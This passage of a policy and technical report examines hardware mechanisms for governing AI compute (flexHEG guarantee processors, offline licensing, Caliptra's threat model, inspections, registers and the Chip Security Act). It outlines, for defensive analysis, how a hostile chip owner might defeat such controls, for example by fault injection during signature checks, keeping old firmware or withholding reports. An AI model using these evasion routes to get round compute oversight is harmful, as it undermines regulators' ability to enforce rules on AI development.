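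A governance policy could be built into new hardware, using a dedicated guarantee processor on the accelerator's chip or circuit board. This processor would have the best access to data and be hard to bypass, but it would take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for vendors to add it to all leading designs and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new accelerators to displace the old ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. The second period assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slowed, older accelerators would stay important for longer.

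A governance policy could be inserted in an interlock, a component on the data path through which everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need less information from the vendor. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for this role because other companies can make one and operators can replace it. But a network card handles traffic between servers or racks. When 72 GPUs in a rack communicate over NVLink, their traffic doesn't pass through the card, so the card would have to read the GPUs' memory to get information about it.

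If integration is straightforward, Petrie and Aarne expect that firmware changes or retrofitted parts could be in use within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for new accelerators. They wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. A project that started in October 2026 and kept to their estimate would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. If work on integrated hardware started at the same time, that hardware would displace older accelerators between 2030 and 2034. These are rough estimates by the people proposing the system, so delays seem more likely than early delivery.

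### How a guarantee processor might judge a workload

The simplest test counts arithmetic operations, since a large training run needs very many of them. Petrie and Aarne explain how interlocks could maintain this count across a cluster.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B. B performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each kept a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every accelerator that could have influenced its data, and sends the whole log with its results. When A receives the entries "A: 2,000" and "B: 1,000", it keeps the highest value for each accelerator and gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would be about 30 megabytes.

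A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were new data. To counter this, auditors could inspect incoming data and register its hash, or the interlock could accept large amounts of data only after a delay. If the limit were $10^{26}$ operations and the delay three months, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$ operations through repeated restarts.

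Counting operations doesn't show what they were for, so the developer could declare each operation and data transfer. The guarantee processors could then assemble the declarations into a *compute graph*, a map of how every result was produced. Software would search the graph for signs of training, such as repeated updates to a model's weights.

The processor also has to check that the declarations are true. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. If it rechecked a random 1/192 of all operations, and a developer had falsified $n$ operations of equal size, the chance of missing every one would be

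$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{192}\right)^n$$

For 1,000 false declarations, this is about 0.5%. Rechecking confirms that the graph is accurate, but another program must still check whether the graph breaks a rule.

That program is the least developed part of the proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to create a language for compute graphs and a system for checking them, four for basic tests such as counting operations, and at least ten for more sophisticated tests. The amount of data is also a problem. They assume that each accelerator runs ten kernels a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce a gigabyte of descriptions every second, and more if kernels were shorter and more frequent.

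A less demanding approach is to classify workloads from power use, memory access and network traffic, without any declarations. A classifier could flag permitted jobs by mistake, and a determined developer could keep modifying a forbidden job until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep it secret from a state.

### Offline licensing

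Offline licensing makes the accelerator stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, which avoids the problem of recognising workloads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tool for situations where the risks justify it or where governments trust the chip's owner less. James Petrie proposed a firmware-based design in 2024 as a near-term way to enforce export controls on AI chips.

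In the general method Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip's firmware uses a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles to track how long the accelerator has run since its last licence. The issuer signs a new licence that states the lowest firmware version it will accept. The owner can deliver the licence by any route, so the accelerator needs no internet connection. The accelerator stops if the licence runs out or the firmware is older than the stated version. The licence would also have to name the chip, so that the owner could not copy it to other chips, and include a fresh value, such as a random number from that chip, so that the owner could not use it twice.

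Licences solve the problem of an owner who ignores updates. They also use fewer steps on Caliptra's counter. The vendor could use one step to exclude all firmware without a licence check. After that, the issuer could ban ordinary old versions by raising the minimum version in the next licence. Further steps would be necessary only for flaws in the licence check, since firmware with a flawed check might ignore the minimum.

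The length of a licence determines how quickly the issuer can act. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s for 54 days. Suppose a company starts a forbidden run of that length on the day it renews its licences, and the regulator discovers the run on day 10. With three-month licences, the run finishes before they expire. With one-week licences, the regulator can refuse the next renewal, and the accelerators stop on day 14 with 40 days of work left. Shorter licences burden owners more, especially those who keep their accelerators off the internet.

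The licence check doesn't examine workloads, so the regulator still has to discover a forbidden run, and the issuer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as logs that auditors review before each renewal. If an accelerator measures its licence in cycles, its owner could also secretly leave it idle and save the unused cycles for a forbidden job.

Owners may fear that the issuer will use renewals to impose ever stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues propose a permanently approved version of the firmware that any owner could return to, with one basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. With Caliptra, the vendor could sign the manifest for this version with the highest permitted SVN, so that no later increase in the counter would exclude it. The MCU's firmware would then have to leave the counter unchanged after installing this version, because raising it to that level would permanently exclude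 every manifest with a lower SVN. The issuer also couldn't withdraw this version if someone found a flaw in it, such as a way around its cluster limit.

### What these designs could reuse

Petrie and Aarne list Caliptra and OpenTitan among the open designs that might serve as at least a minimal guarantee processor. Caliptra's limited role makes it better suited to supporting a guarantee processor than to being one. It could check the processor's firmware, protect its keys and sign its reports, while other circuits monitored the workload. The device certificates that accelerators already use for SPDM could also help a governance service identify which devices belong to a cluster.

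| Design | Could reuse | Would still need | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG in existing firmware | Secure boot, firmware signatures, SPDM reports | Workload checks; the vendor's signature | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| FlexHEG in new hardware | Caliptra for identity, boot checks and signing | A processor with access to workload data | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators |
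| Interlock in a network card | The card's own root of trust, certificates and encryption circuits | Traffic inspection and a shared count of operations | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Offline licensing | Caliptra's signature checks and chip identity | A secure clock or cycle counter, an issuer, and evidence about workloads | No separate estimate |

Offline licensing fits Caliptra best because checking a licence is a control-plane task. Caliptra can already verify signatures for other parts of the chip, and a policy program in the MCU could act on the result. The vendor would have to add a secure clock or cycle counter, because CHIPS Alliance doesn't list one among Caliptra's services. The vendor could add a licence check to accelerators already in data centres through a firmware update, if the chips have a suitable clock or counter and reject older firmware that lacks the check.

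## When the chip's owner is the adversary

A licence check in an accelerator's firmware works only if the owner can't get around it. Caliptra's designers were mostly worried about people other than the owner, such as suppliers, tenants and intruders who might alter a cloud operator's chips. A governing party also wants proof that the operator hasn't altered them, and the operator has physical access to the chips, plenty of time and often a lot of money.

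### Two security problems

CHIPS Alliance has in mind a customer who wants accurate reports from its chips and loses little by disconnecting a suspicious one. For example, an operator that buys 10,000 accelerators might request a report from each before connecting it, and remove any card whose report is wrong or missing.

Now suppose a regulator asks for the same 10,000 reports. The messages and signatures are identical, but the owner may prefer a false answer.

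| | Operator checks its own chips | Governing party checks the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Supplier, tenant or intruder | The owner |
| Attacker's access | In transit, or through software | For the chip's whole life |
| Chips to practise on | Usually few | Possibly thousands |
| Attacker must hide from | The operator | Inspectors, if there are any |
| If a chip doesn't answer | The operator disconnects it | The owner can keep using it |

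Confidential computing is an intermediate case, because the tenant doesn't fully trust the operator. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestation evidence, assumes that the cloud provider may control the host's operating system and network but can't make the chip sign a false report. Researchers have published physical attacks on protected computing environments. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) explicitly excludes such attacks, but a regulator would need protection against them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that workload attestation on AI accelerators needs more research and development before it is good enough for governance.

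### Caliptra's threat model

CHIPS Alliance assumes that a physical attacker can reach all of the chip's pins, connectors and ports. Its threat model includes attacks that leave the chip's package closed:

| Medium | Observing the chip | Disturbing the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic radiation | Measuring what the chip gives off | Directing radiation at it |
| Electricity | Reading signals at the pins | Changing them |
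| Temperature | Measuring it | Heating the chip above 100 °C or pouring liquid nitrogen over it |
| Sound | Recording it | Not listed |

An owner can discover a chip's secret key by measuring its power use and radiation, which vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Disturbing the chip can also make its processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature.

For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker already controls all the changeable code on the SoC, including Caliptra's own firmware. If the hardware works as designed, even an owner with that much control can't read the unique device secret (UDS) through software.

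Attacks that require removing the package lid are out of scope. One reason is that CHIPS Alliance publishes a circuit description and leaves the physical design, including any shielding, to the chip maker. Another is that the specification mainly addresses an attacker in the supply chain who has unlimited time with a chip but wants to pass it on without raising suspicion. The chip maker should shield the fuses so well that this attacker has to destroy the chip to read them. The attacker would then have secrets from a chip that no longer works and would need to slip a counterfeit into the delivery, which CHIPS Alliance considers possible only for a very powerful adversary.

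An owner doesn't have to deliver the chip to anyone. It can open one, write it off and buy another.

The draft is inconsistent about defences against attacks on a closed package. The threat model calls countermeasures against disturbances and power analysis a "strong recommendation", but a later section says that Caliptra "shall implement" them. The highest priority is to stop attacks that extract secrets and leave the chip intact. CHIPS Alliance requires defences against observation only for "extremely resourceful attackers", because Caliptra occupies less than a square millimetre of a large chip and the rest of the chip produces many confusing signals. A state trying to evade a treaty could well be that resourceful.

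CHIPS Alliance's *integration spec* says that chip makers "shall" run Caliptra from a clock on the chip, hide the key that unscrambles the UDS, and tell Caliptra when the chip is in a debug state. It says only that they "should" shield the fuses and defend against attackers who stop, disturb or speed up an external clock. For most of these items, the required evidence is a "statement of conformance", which is the chip maker's own assurance, but several of the fuse requirements call for a test on the finished chip. A regulator would want independent tests of the rest too, for example through a S.A.F.E. review that includes physical attacks.

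### Updates that an owner can block

CHIPS Alliance concedes that "a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities", wherever they are implemented. An owner could disconnect the link that delivers new firmware or cut the power before the chip finishes storing it. CHIPS Alliance uses this point to justify leaving update and recovery out of the Caliptra core. Nothing inside the chip could guarantee that these functions work against someone with physical access, so handling them elsewhere doesn't make the chip less secure.

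A cloud operator can tolerate this because it notices when an intruder blocks an update, and it repairs or replaces the machine. But a governing party can't repair or replace an unwilling owner's chips, so the owner can keep the old version.

The concession doesn't extend to signature checks. An owner who blocks an update still can't make the chip accept unsigned firmware that way.

### Four guarantees under a hostile owner

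Suppose the owner of the 10,000 accelerators wants to remove the power cap in the approved firmware $P$. The owner has written $P'$, which has no cap, and also has $P_0$, a release from before the vendor introduced the cap.

*Device identity* depends on two secrets in the fuses. One of them, the field entropy, doesn't protect against the owner, who programs it and has years to try to read it back. With both secrets, the owner could write software that computes the chip's chain of keys and signs a report containing $H(P)$, whatever the accelerator is running.

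*Reported firmware* is easier to falsify, because the owner may not need any secrets. The owner could exploit a flaw in approved firmware after Caliptra has measured it, or run $P_0$ most of the time and restart with $P$ whenever it expects a check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore looks for ways to show that the approved firmware is continuously present, including a hardware counter that reveals firmware swaps, electricity meters outside the chip, and queries at random times with a short deadline. OCP recommends that devices respond within 15 seconds of power-on, so a deadline of one or two seconds might not leave enough time to restart with $P$. However, a slow network would cause false alarms with such a short deadline.

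*Refusal of unsigned firmware* is harder for the owner to defeat. The owner doesn't have the vendor's private key, so it would have to disturb the chip during the signature check. CHIPS Alliance lists this kind of attack as possible for a "proficient" attacker, one level below an expert. Its countermeasures include making critical decisions more than once, checking fuse values for errors, and monitoring the chip's environment.

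If one attempt in 1,000 still succeeded and each took ten seconds, the owner would need almost three hours per chip on average. Attacking all 10,000 accelerators would take about three years with one set of equipment, or 12 days with 100 sets. The owner would also have to repeat the attack after every cold boot.

An owner that is also the vendor wouldn't need a physical attack. In the 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips as committed to using Caliptra. On those chips, one company could control both the vendor's and the owner's signing keys and approve $P'$ in the normal way. A governing party would need joint control of the vendor's keys to prevent this.

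*Anti-rollback* is the weakest of the four guarantees, because the owner can leave the fuse counter unchanged and keep using $P_0$. If someone has already raised the counter, the owner might be able to make the chip misread it. CHIPS Alliance lists only environmental monitoring and protection as countermeasures against this. An accurate report would reveal the old firmware, so the owner would still have to falsify or withhold the report.

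### One chip's key and a whole product line

An owner who extracts the secrets of one accelerator can imitate only that accelerator. How much this limits the owner depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier accepts any 10,000 valid reports, the owner could produce all of them with the secrets of that one chip. If the verifier expects one report from each chip on a register, the owner would need the secrets of every chip it wanted to imitate.

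When extracting a chip's identity destroys the chip, the owner loses one accelerator for each identity it steals. The owner gains computing power only if it has an unregistered accelerator to run in place of the destroyed one.

Every chip in a product line may use the same key to unscramble its UDS, although CHIPS Alliance prefers a key derived from tiny physical differences between individual chips. It expects any shared secret to become worthless within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can get it by destroying one chip, and nobody will notice that a single chip is missing. An attacker with the shared key still has to read each chip's own fuses to learn its UDS.

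A mistake in Caliptra's ROM could affect the whole product line. A stolen vendor signing key could too, because a hostile owner has no reason to set the fuses that revoke it.

The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says that evading rules on AI development would require compromising many devices, but stealing a powerful model from protected hardware might require only one. If tampering takes hours or destroys a chip each time, that is a serious obstacle to an illegal training run on 10,000 accelerators, but much less of an obstacle to stealing a secret that every accelerator holds.

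### When the owner stops answering

The owner may not need to tamper with anything, because it can ignore the regulator's requests, or disconnect the management network that carries them, while the accelerators keep working. SPDM cannot compel a reply. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that users in a system based only on verification could stop providing evidence at any time.

A missing report is also ambiguous. If repairs or network faults keep 1% of the 10,000 accelerators offline on an ordinary day, the regulator would receive no answer from 100 chips even if the owner were honest. A dishonest owner could hide some forbidden work among these failures, although 100 accelerators aren't enough for a very large training run.

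The regulator therefore needs a rule for chips that stop reporting. For example, it could require an explanation within a day and an inspection if the chip still isn't reporting after three days. It also needs to know who controls the chip. If all 10,000 accelerators stop reporting together, the regulator has a strong reason to suspect a violation, but earlier reports can't show what the chips are doing now.

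### Enclosures and inspections

A secure enclosure like the one in the flexHEG proposal could contain sensors that permanently disable the device if someone tries to open it. This would address the main gap in Caliptra's threat model, because the secrets could be gone before the attacker reached the fuses. O'Gara and colleagues say that such protection may have to withstand attackers as capable as states.

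Aarne and Petrie doubt that the first enclosures would be perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. Engineers can check parts of a logical design mathematically, but this is much harder for a physical barrier. Commercial products also tend to have less demanding threat models, and competition pushes companies to release them before testing them thoroughly.

Rival countries would also have to trust whoever designed the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside another's, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Alternatively, each bloc could design the enclosures for the other's chips, and would then have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. But an enclosure can't prevent an attack through flawed firmware, because the attacker doesn't have to open the enclosure.

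Inspections could find damaged seals, altered circuit boards or missing accelerators. If the owner has tampered with $n$ chips and inspectors select each chip with probability $p$, the chance that they select at least one of the altered chips is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Aarne and Petrie apply this calculation to factory tests of new devices. Testing one in every 1,000 devices gives a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered devices. In a data centre, inspectors who examined 1% of the accelerators would have the same chance of selecting at least one of 100 altered chips, but only about a 10% chance if the owner had altered ten. They would also have to recognise the tampering.

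Aarne and Petrie propose monitoring the chips between visits with tamper-resistant cameras and logs of when each device was switched on or off. The owner would have to explain any gaps, which would make it harder to secretly take a chip to a laboratory for a week. The cameras would have to be positioned so that they didn't reveal what the accelerators were computing.

Inspectors also need to know that the chip's design contains no hidden circuits. They could take some chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the concern that this may be too slow, since modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Taking chips apart also destroys them, so it can provide only statistical evidence about the chips still in use.

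### Registers and expiring permissions

A register lists every accelerator, its owner and preferably its location. Inspectors can use it to choose chips at random, and a regulator can use it to trace a missing report to a particular company. Aarne and Petrie would also send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Otherwise an owner could declare working chips broken and keep them to practice attacks on or to use in secret.

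The register covers only the chips entered in it, so an owner could build a data centre from smuggled accelerators or from chips without the required security features. Aarne and Petrie therefore want registers of chip factories and some manufacturing equipment as well. They expect intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres, as those agencies have looked for undeclared nuclear facilities. Small numbers of unregistered chips would probably still escape notice, but this matters less for rules about the largest models.

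If an accelerator needs a new licence every week and the issuer requires a valid report before granting each one, an owner who stops reporting loses the use of the chip within a week. The issuer could also refuse to renew the licence of a chip that inspectors can't find at its registered location.

A hostile owner would then attack the licence check itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. The proposed design spreads many security blocks across the chip, so that every route for data or computation passes through several. The blocks make critical checks at random times, which makes them harder to disturb all at once. Secure enclosures could add protection. This design is much more demanding than a single licence check in the MCU's firmware, and vendors can't add the circuits to existing chips.

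### When detection is enough

A governing party doesn't always need a chip that nobody can break. If it can detect tampering and identify the owner, the threat of punishment may be enough. In a simple model, where $q$ is the chance of detection, $L$ the cost of the punishment and $G$ the owner's gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay if

$$qL > G$$

With a 63% chance of detection, the punishment would have to be about 1.6 times as large as the gain the owner hoped for to deter it. Fines or the loss of future chip supplies might deter a company, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage might accept almost any punishment.

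Detection also has to come early enough. An inspection that finds opened enclosures a month after a training run ends can support a penalty, but the owner already has the model and can copy it. To enforce a rule against large training runs, the governing party would need to inspect at intervals shorter than the shortest run it wanted to prevent.

Deterrence has little effect on an owner that has already decided to break the agreement openly. Other countries could withhold new accelerators and licences, but the owner could keep using its existing accelerators if it could disable their licence checks. The time and equipment needed to disable the checks on each chip would then determine how quickly the owner could assemble a large cluster.

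## Whether the companies and standards bodies would accept it

A governing party that wants its rules in an accelerator's firmware needs the chip's vendor to cooperate, and some designs also need the vendor's competitors to agree. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly control Caliptra. OCP and DMTF make decisions by agreement among a larger group of companies. A government can act without the agreement of these groups by passing a law that applies directly to the vendor. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing such a law about the location of exported chips.

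### Who decides

Caliptra's Technical Advisory Committee (TAC) consists of the four founding companies. According to CHIPS Alliance, the TAC settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and also decides the project's governance and trademark licensing.

The slides that describe this rule don't give the number of votes per company. If the four companies have equal votes, a proposal needs the support of three, so any two can block it but one cannot. If the threshold applies only to votes cast, two companies could also pass a proposal while the other two abstain. With equal votes, AMD and NVIDIA, which mostly sell accelerators, could together block a governance feature, and so could Google and Microsoft, which buy accelerators and also design their own.

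Anyone can attend the project's meetings, and anyone who signs a free contributor agreement can propose changes. Whitehead and Trippel, in *Caliptra Contributing Process*, count a change as large if it affects the architecture, the boot process, the commands or the security posture, among other things. The proposer of a large change must publish a request for comments with the reasons for the change, the alternatives, a test plan and the people who will maintain it. The TAC must approve the request before the project accepts any code for the change. A third signer in Caliptra's ROM would count as a large change on several of these grounds. A regulator could write the proposal and even the code, but would have no vote.

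CHIPS Alliance has a separate Technical Advisory Council, which coordinates all its projects under a governing board. A regulator would probably gain little by appealing to the council, because Caliptra has its own charter. The founding companies also have influence on the board, since CHIPS Alliance lists a Google engineer as its chair and an AMD representative as a member.

OCP and DMTF have more members, and neither has an equivalent group of four. At OCP, engineers from member companies draft a specification in a project group, and OCP reviews it before publication. At DMTF, member companies draft a standard in a working group and vote on its release. Neither organisation can make a company build what it publishes. A single company would struggle to block a governance feature at either organisation, but a feature that most large members disliked would probably not be approved.

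### The licence and the trademark

CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a company can change the code, build it into a chip and sell the chip without publishing its changes. The licence doesn't cover the Caliptra name, and manufacturers need the trademark audit that Keysight describes to use it.

A vendor that added a third signer to its own copy of the ROM could still sell the chip, but it would probably have to stop calling the security block Caliptra, because CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use the code unmodified. A cloud operator that requires the trademark could then reject the chip. The vendor could also no longer rely on audits of the shared code and would need separate audits of its modified ROM.

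### What a vendor can add without permission

CHIPS Alliance describes the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware of Caliptra 2.0 as "consortium governed". The MCU's firmware belongs to the vendor, which can add a policy program to it without asking the TAC.

| Change | Who must agree | New chip needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's policy on acceptable firmware | Whoever runs the verifier | No |
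| Joint control of the vendor's signing keys | Vendor | No |
| Policy program in MCU firmware | Vendor, and the owner as second signer | No, if the chip uses subsystem mode |
| Vendor-defined SPDM message | Vendor | No |
| Standard SPDM message | DMTF's members | Usually not |
| Requirement in an OCP profile | OCP's members | Depends on the requirement |
| New command in Caliptra's runtime firmware | TAC | No |
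| Third signer in Caliptra's ROM | TAC | Yes |

The TAC therefore can't veto most of the designs a regulator might use. If NVIDIA built a GPU with subsystem mode, it could put a licence check in the MCU's firmware, and AMD couldn't stop it.

If NVIDIA added the check, AMD wouldn't have to do the same, and customers who disliked the restriction could switch to AMD's unrestricted accelerators. A common standard would remove that disadvantage among the companies that followed it. A vendor that expected to have to restrict its chips anyway might therefore want the TAC or OCP to adopt the feature for everyone.

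### The case that they would refuse

The argument that the companies would refuse has four premises:

1. Caliptra's purpose is partly to give owners control of their chips, and a governance policy would take some of that control away.
2. Customers would suspect that a chip with an outsider's controls contained a backdoor.
3. The companies could agree on Caliptra because it does so little.
4. The code is open, so anyone who disliked a governance feature could remove it.

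If these are all true, the TAC would probably reject a governance feature, and companies would avoid it even if the TAC accepted it.

Owner control is an explicit goal of CHIPS Alliance, which wants device owners to be able to block any update they haven't authorized. It also lists renewable identity as a benefit for the second-hand market, because a buyer doesn't have to trust an identity certificate that nobody can revoke. A regulator with a register of accelerators would instead want an identity that stays with the chip through every sale.

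Owners already depend on the vendor's signature, which large cloud operators accept because it protects them. Requiring a governing party's signature would be a further restriction of the same kind, but the vendor's veto comes with a product the owner wants, while a regulator's veto may bring the owner no benefit. Google and Microsoft would also give up control both as owners of accelerators and as designers of their own. The loss of owner control is therefore a strong reason to expect the TAC to refuse, though a single vendor could still agree.

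Caliptra's scope is deliberately minimal. CHIPS Alliance says a narrow specification speeds up industry agreement and adoption, and it leaves advanced uses to a later roadmap. A governance feature would bring a political dispute into a project whose members are competitors.

However, the scope has grown a lot since version 1.0, most of all with subsystem mode. The TAC evidently adds features when its members want them, so a narrow scope would not stop it from adding a governance feature if enough members had a reason to.

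A vendor or a government could get around the TAC's decision by *forking* the open code, which means developing a separate version of it. If the TAC required a governing party's signature, a vendor could drop the requirement, and if the TAC refused, a government could pay a chip designer to add it. They would have to do this before the chip was made, so an owner couldn't remove a third signer from a finished accelerator by downloading different code. A legal requirement would apply to the chip on sale, whichever version of the code the vendor had started from.

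### NVIDIA's statement against kill switches

The fear of suspected backdoors has the best evidence. In summer 2025, after the US lifted export restrictions on NVIDIA's H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the agency also demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor. NVIDIA denied that one existed.

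NVIDIA responded that August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber. He rejects proposals to build in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. He says such a control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who took it over could disable important infrastructure. He also argues that the mere existence of a government backdoor makes users trust a product less.

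The security argument applies to some designs more than others. If every accelerator needed a weekly licence from one issuer, an attacker who kept the issuer offline for more than a week could stop all of them, which is the single point of failure Reber warns about. If firmware needed signatures from a regulator, the vendor and the owner, an attacker who stole the regulator's key could not install anything with that key alone. A design that relies on a verifier's policy adds nothing to the chip.

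Reber's example of failure is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way to recover the keys itself. He says that researchers found flaws that malicious parties could exploit. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T demonstrated in 1994, let the chip's own users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The chip checked the data that gave the government access against a value of only 16 bits, so a user could expect random data to pass after about $2^{16}$, or 65,536, attempts. Clipper is therefore also a warning to governing parties that owners will look for a way around the rule.

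Reber makes an exception for software features that are optional and under the user's control, such as remote wipe on smartphones. He says NVIDIA supports open diagnostic and monitoring tools that run with the user's knowledge and consent. Every buyer could read a public governance policy, which would satisfy the demand for knowledge, but the policy has to bind owners who object, so it wouldn't give users the control Reber asks for.

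The Chinese agency summoned NVIDIA even though no American law required tracking in AI chips at the time, which shows that suspicion doesn't depend on whether a control exists. Open designs could help somewhat, since a foreign buyer can read Caliptra's code, but the buyer would still have to trust the vendor's own boot code and wiring. Chinese buyers might more readily accept a treaty that China had signed than an American rule.

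The commercial cost of Chinese suspicion has fallen since 2025. In August 2026, NVIDIA described its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. NVIDIA therefore has little of that revenue left to lose, but it could still lose customers elsewhere who worry about American control of their computers.

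### Security guidance and buyers' demands

The US government has already influenced Caliptra's design without a seat on the TAC. In 2022, the National Security Agency published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a list of algorithms for computer systems that handle national security information. It includes the quantum-resistant algorithms ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024. CHIPS Alliance's roadmap puts ML-DSA-87 in Caliptra 2.0 and ML-KEM-1024 in 2.1, and labels both releases "CNSA 2.0 Compliant".

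The four companies' work on CNSA 2.0 shows that they will put effort into meeting a government's requirements if they want to sell to that government or its suppliers. But it is weak evidence that they would accept a governing party's signature, which would take control from the owner, because the new algorithms protect every customer without taking control from anyone.

Large buyers can also demand features. *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter article from soon after the 2022 launch, reported that Microsoft and Google seemed certain to require Caliptra from their chip suppliers. The article based this on conversations with a few engineers. There is still little public evidence of Caliptra in accelerators, so the prediction may have been too confident.

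A government could use its own purchases in the same way. A ministry ordering 20,000 accelerators for public research could require MCU firmware that runs only with a regulator's approval, and a vendor might well write that firmware to win the contract. But the policy would cover only those chips, and the owners most likely to break a rule on large training runs wouldn't order chips that enforce it.

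European law already gives vendors another reason to build in better firmware security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers secure boot, secure updates and key protection, and here too the requirements protect the customer. Keysight says chip makers increasingly see Caliptra as a foundation for meeting the Act, though the company sells the audits and so has an interest in this view.

### NVIDIA's location software

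NVIDIA went further in 2025, when it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can verify the identity and location of data-centre GPUs. Customers install a small program on their servers that collects basic information about the GPUs and servers and sends it to a cloud service managed by NVIDIA, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* (2026). The tool doesn't put a GPS receiver or a remote off switch in the chip. Customers can use the results as evidence that the chips are where they should be.

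At first this fitted Reber's exception for optional software. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the US (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Their GPUs' identities and locations would be available for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control enforcer. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners.

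NVIDIA's requirement is the best evidence that a major vendor will monitor its own customers for a government. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. NVIDIA introduced the requirement as a commercial condition and didn't need a decision from CHIPS Alliance, OCP or DMTF.

The tool is much weaker than a governance admission policy. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedure for neoclouds that don't comply. The monitoring program runs on the customer's server, so a customer could switch it off, and the GPUs would presumably keep working. NVIDIA could then refuse to sell that customer more chips, but this would only deter companies that expect to need more.

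NVIDIA also made the announcement under heavy political pressure, in the week its chief executive was due to testify to Congress. It may not have been willing to do so a year earlier.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make this kind of tracking a legal duty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

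The mechanism is broadly defined as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the examples include periodic inspections of the site where the buyer may keep the chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the other options are statements from companies and location signals from the GPU. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. In the March text, the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law. The department could therefore hardly use this clause to demand a security circuit that nobody had yet built.

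Location signals are the strictest option. A server with a known position sends the chip a fresh random number and measures the time $t$ until a signed reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake the location, the owner would need to extract the chip's signing key and answer from a computer near the server.

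The industry's statements about feasibility conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone proves little. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later is better evidence that some form of tracking is practical.

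Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an owner with advance warning could hide the evidence.

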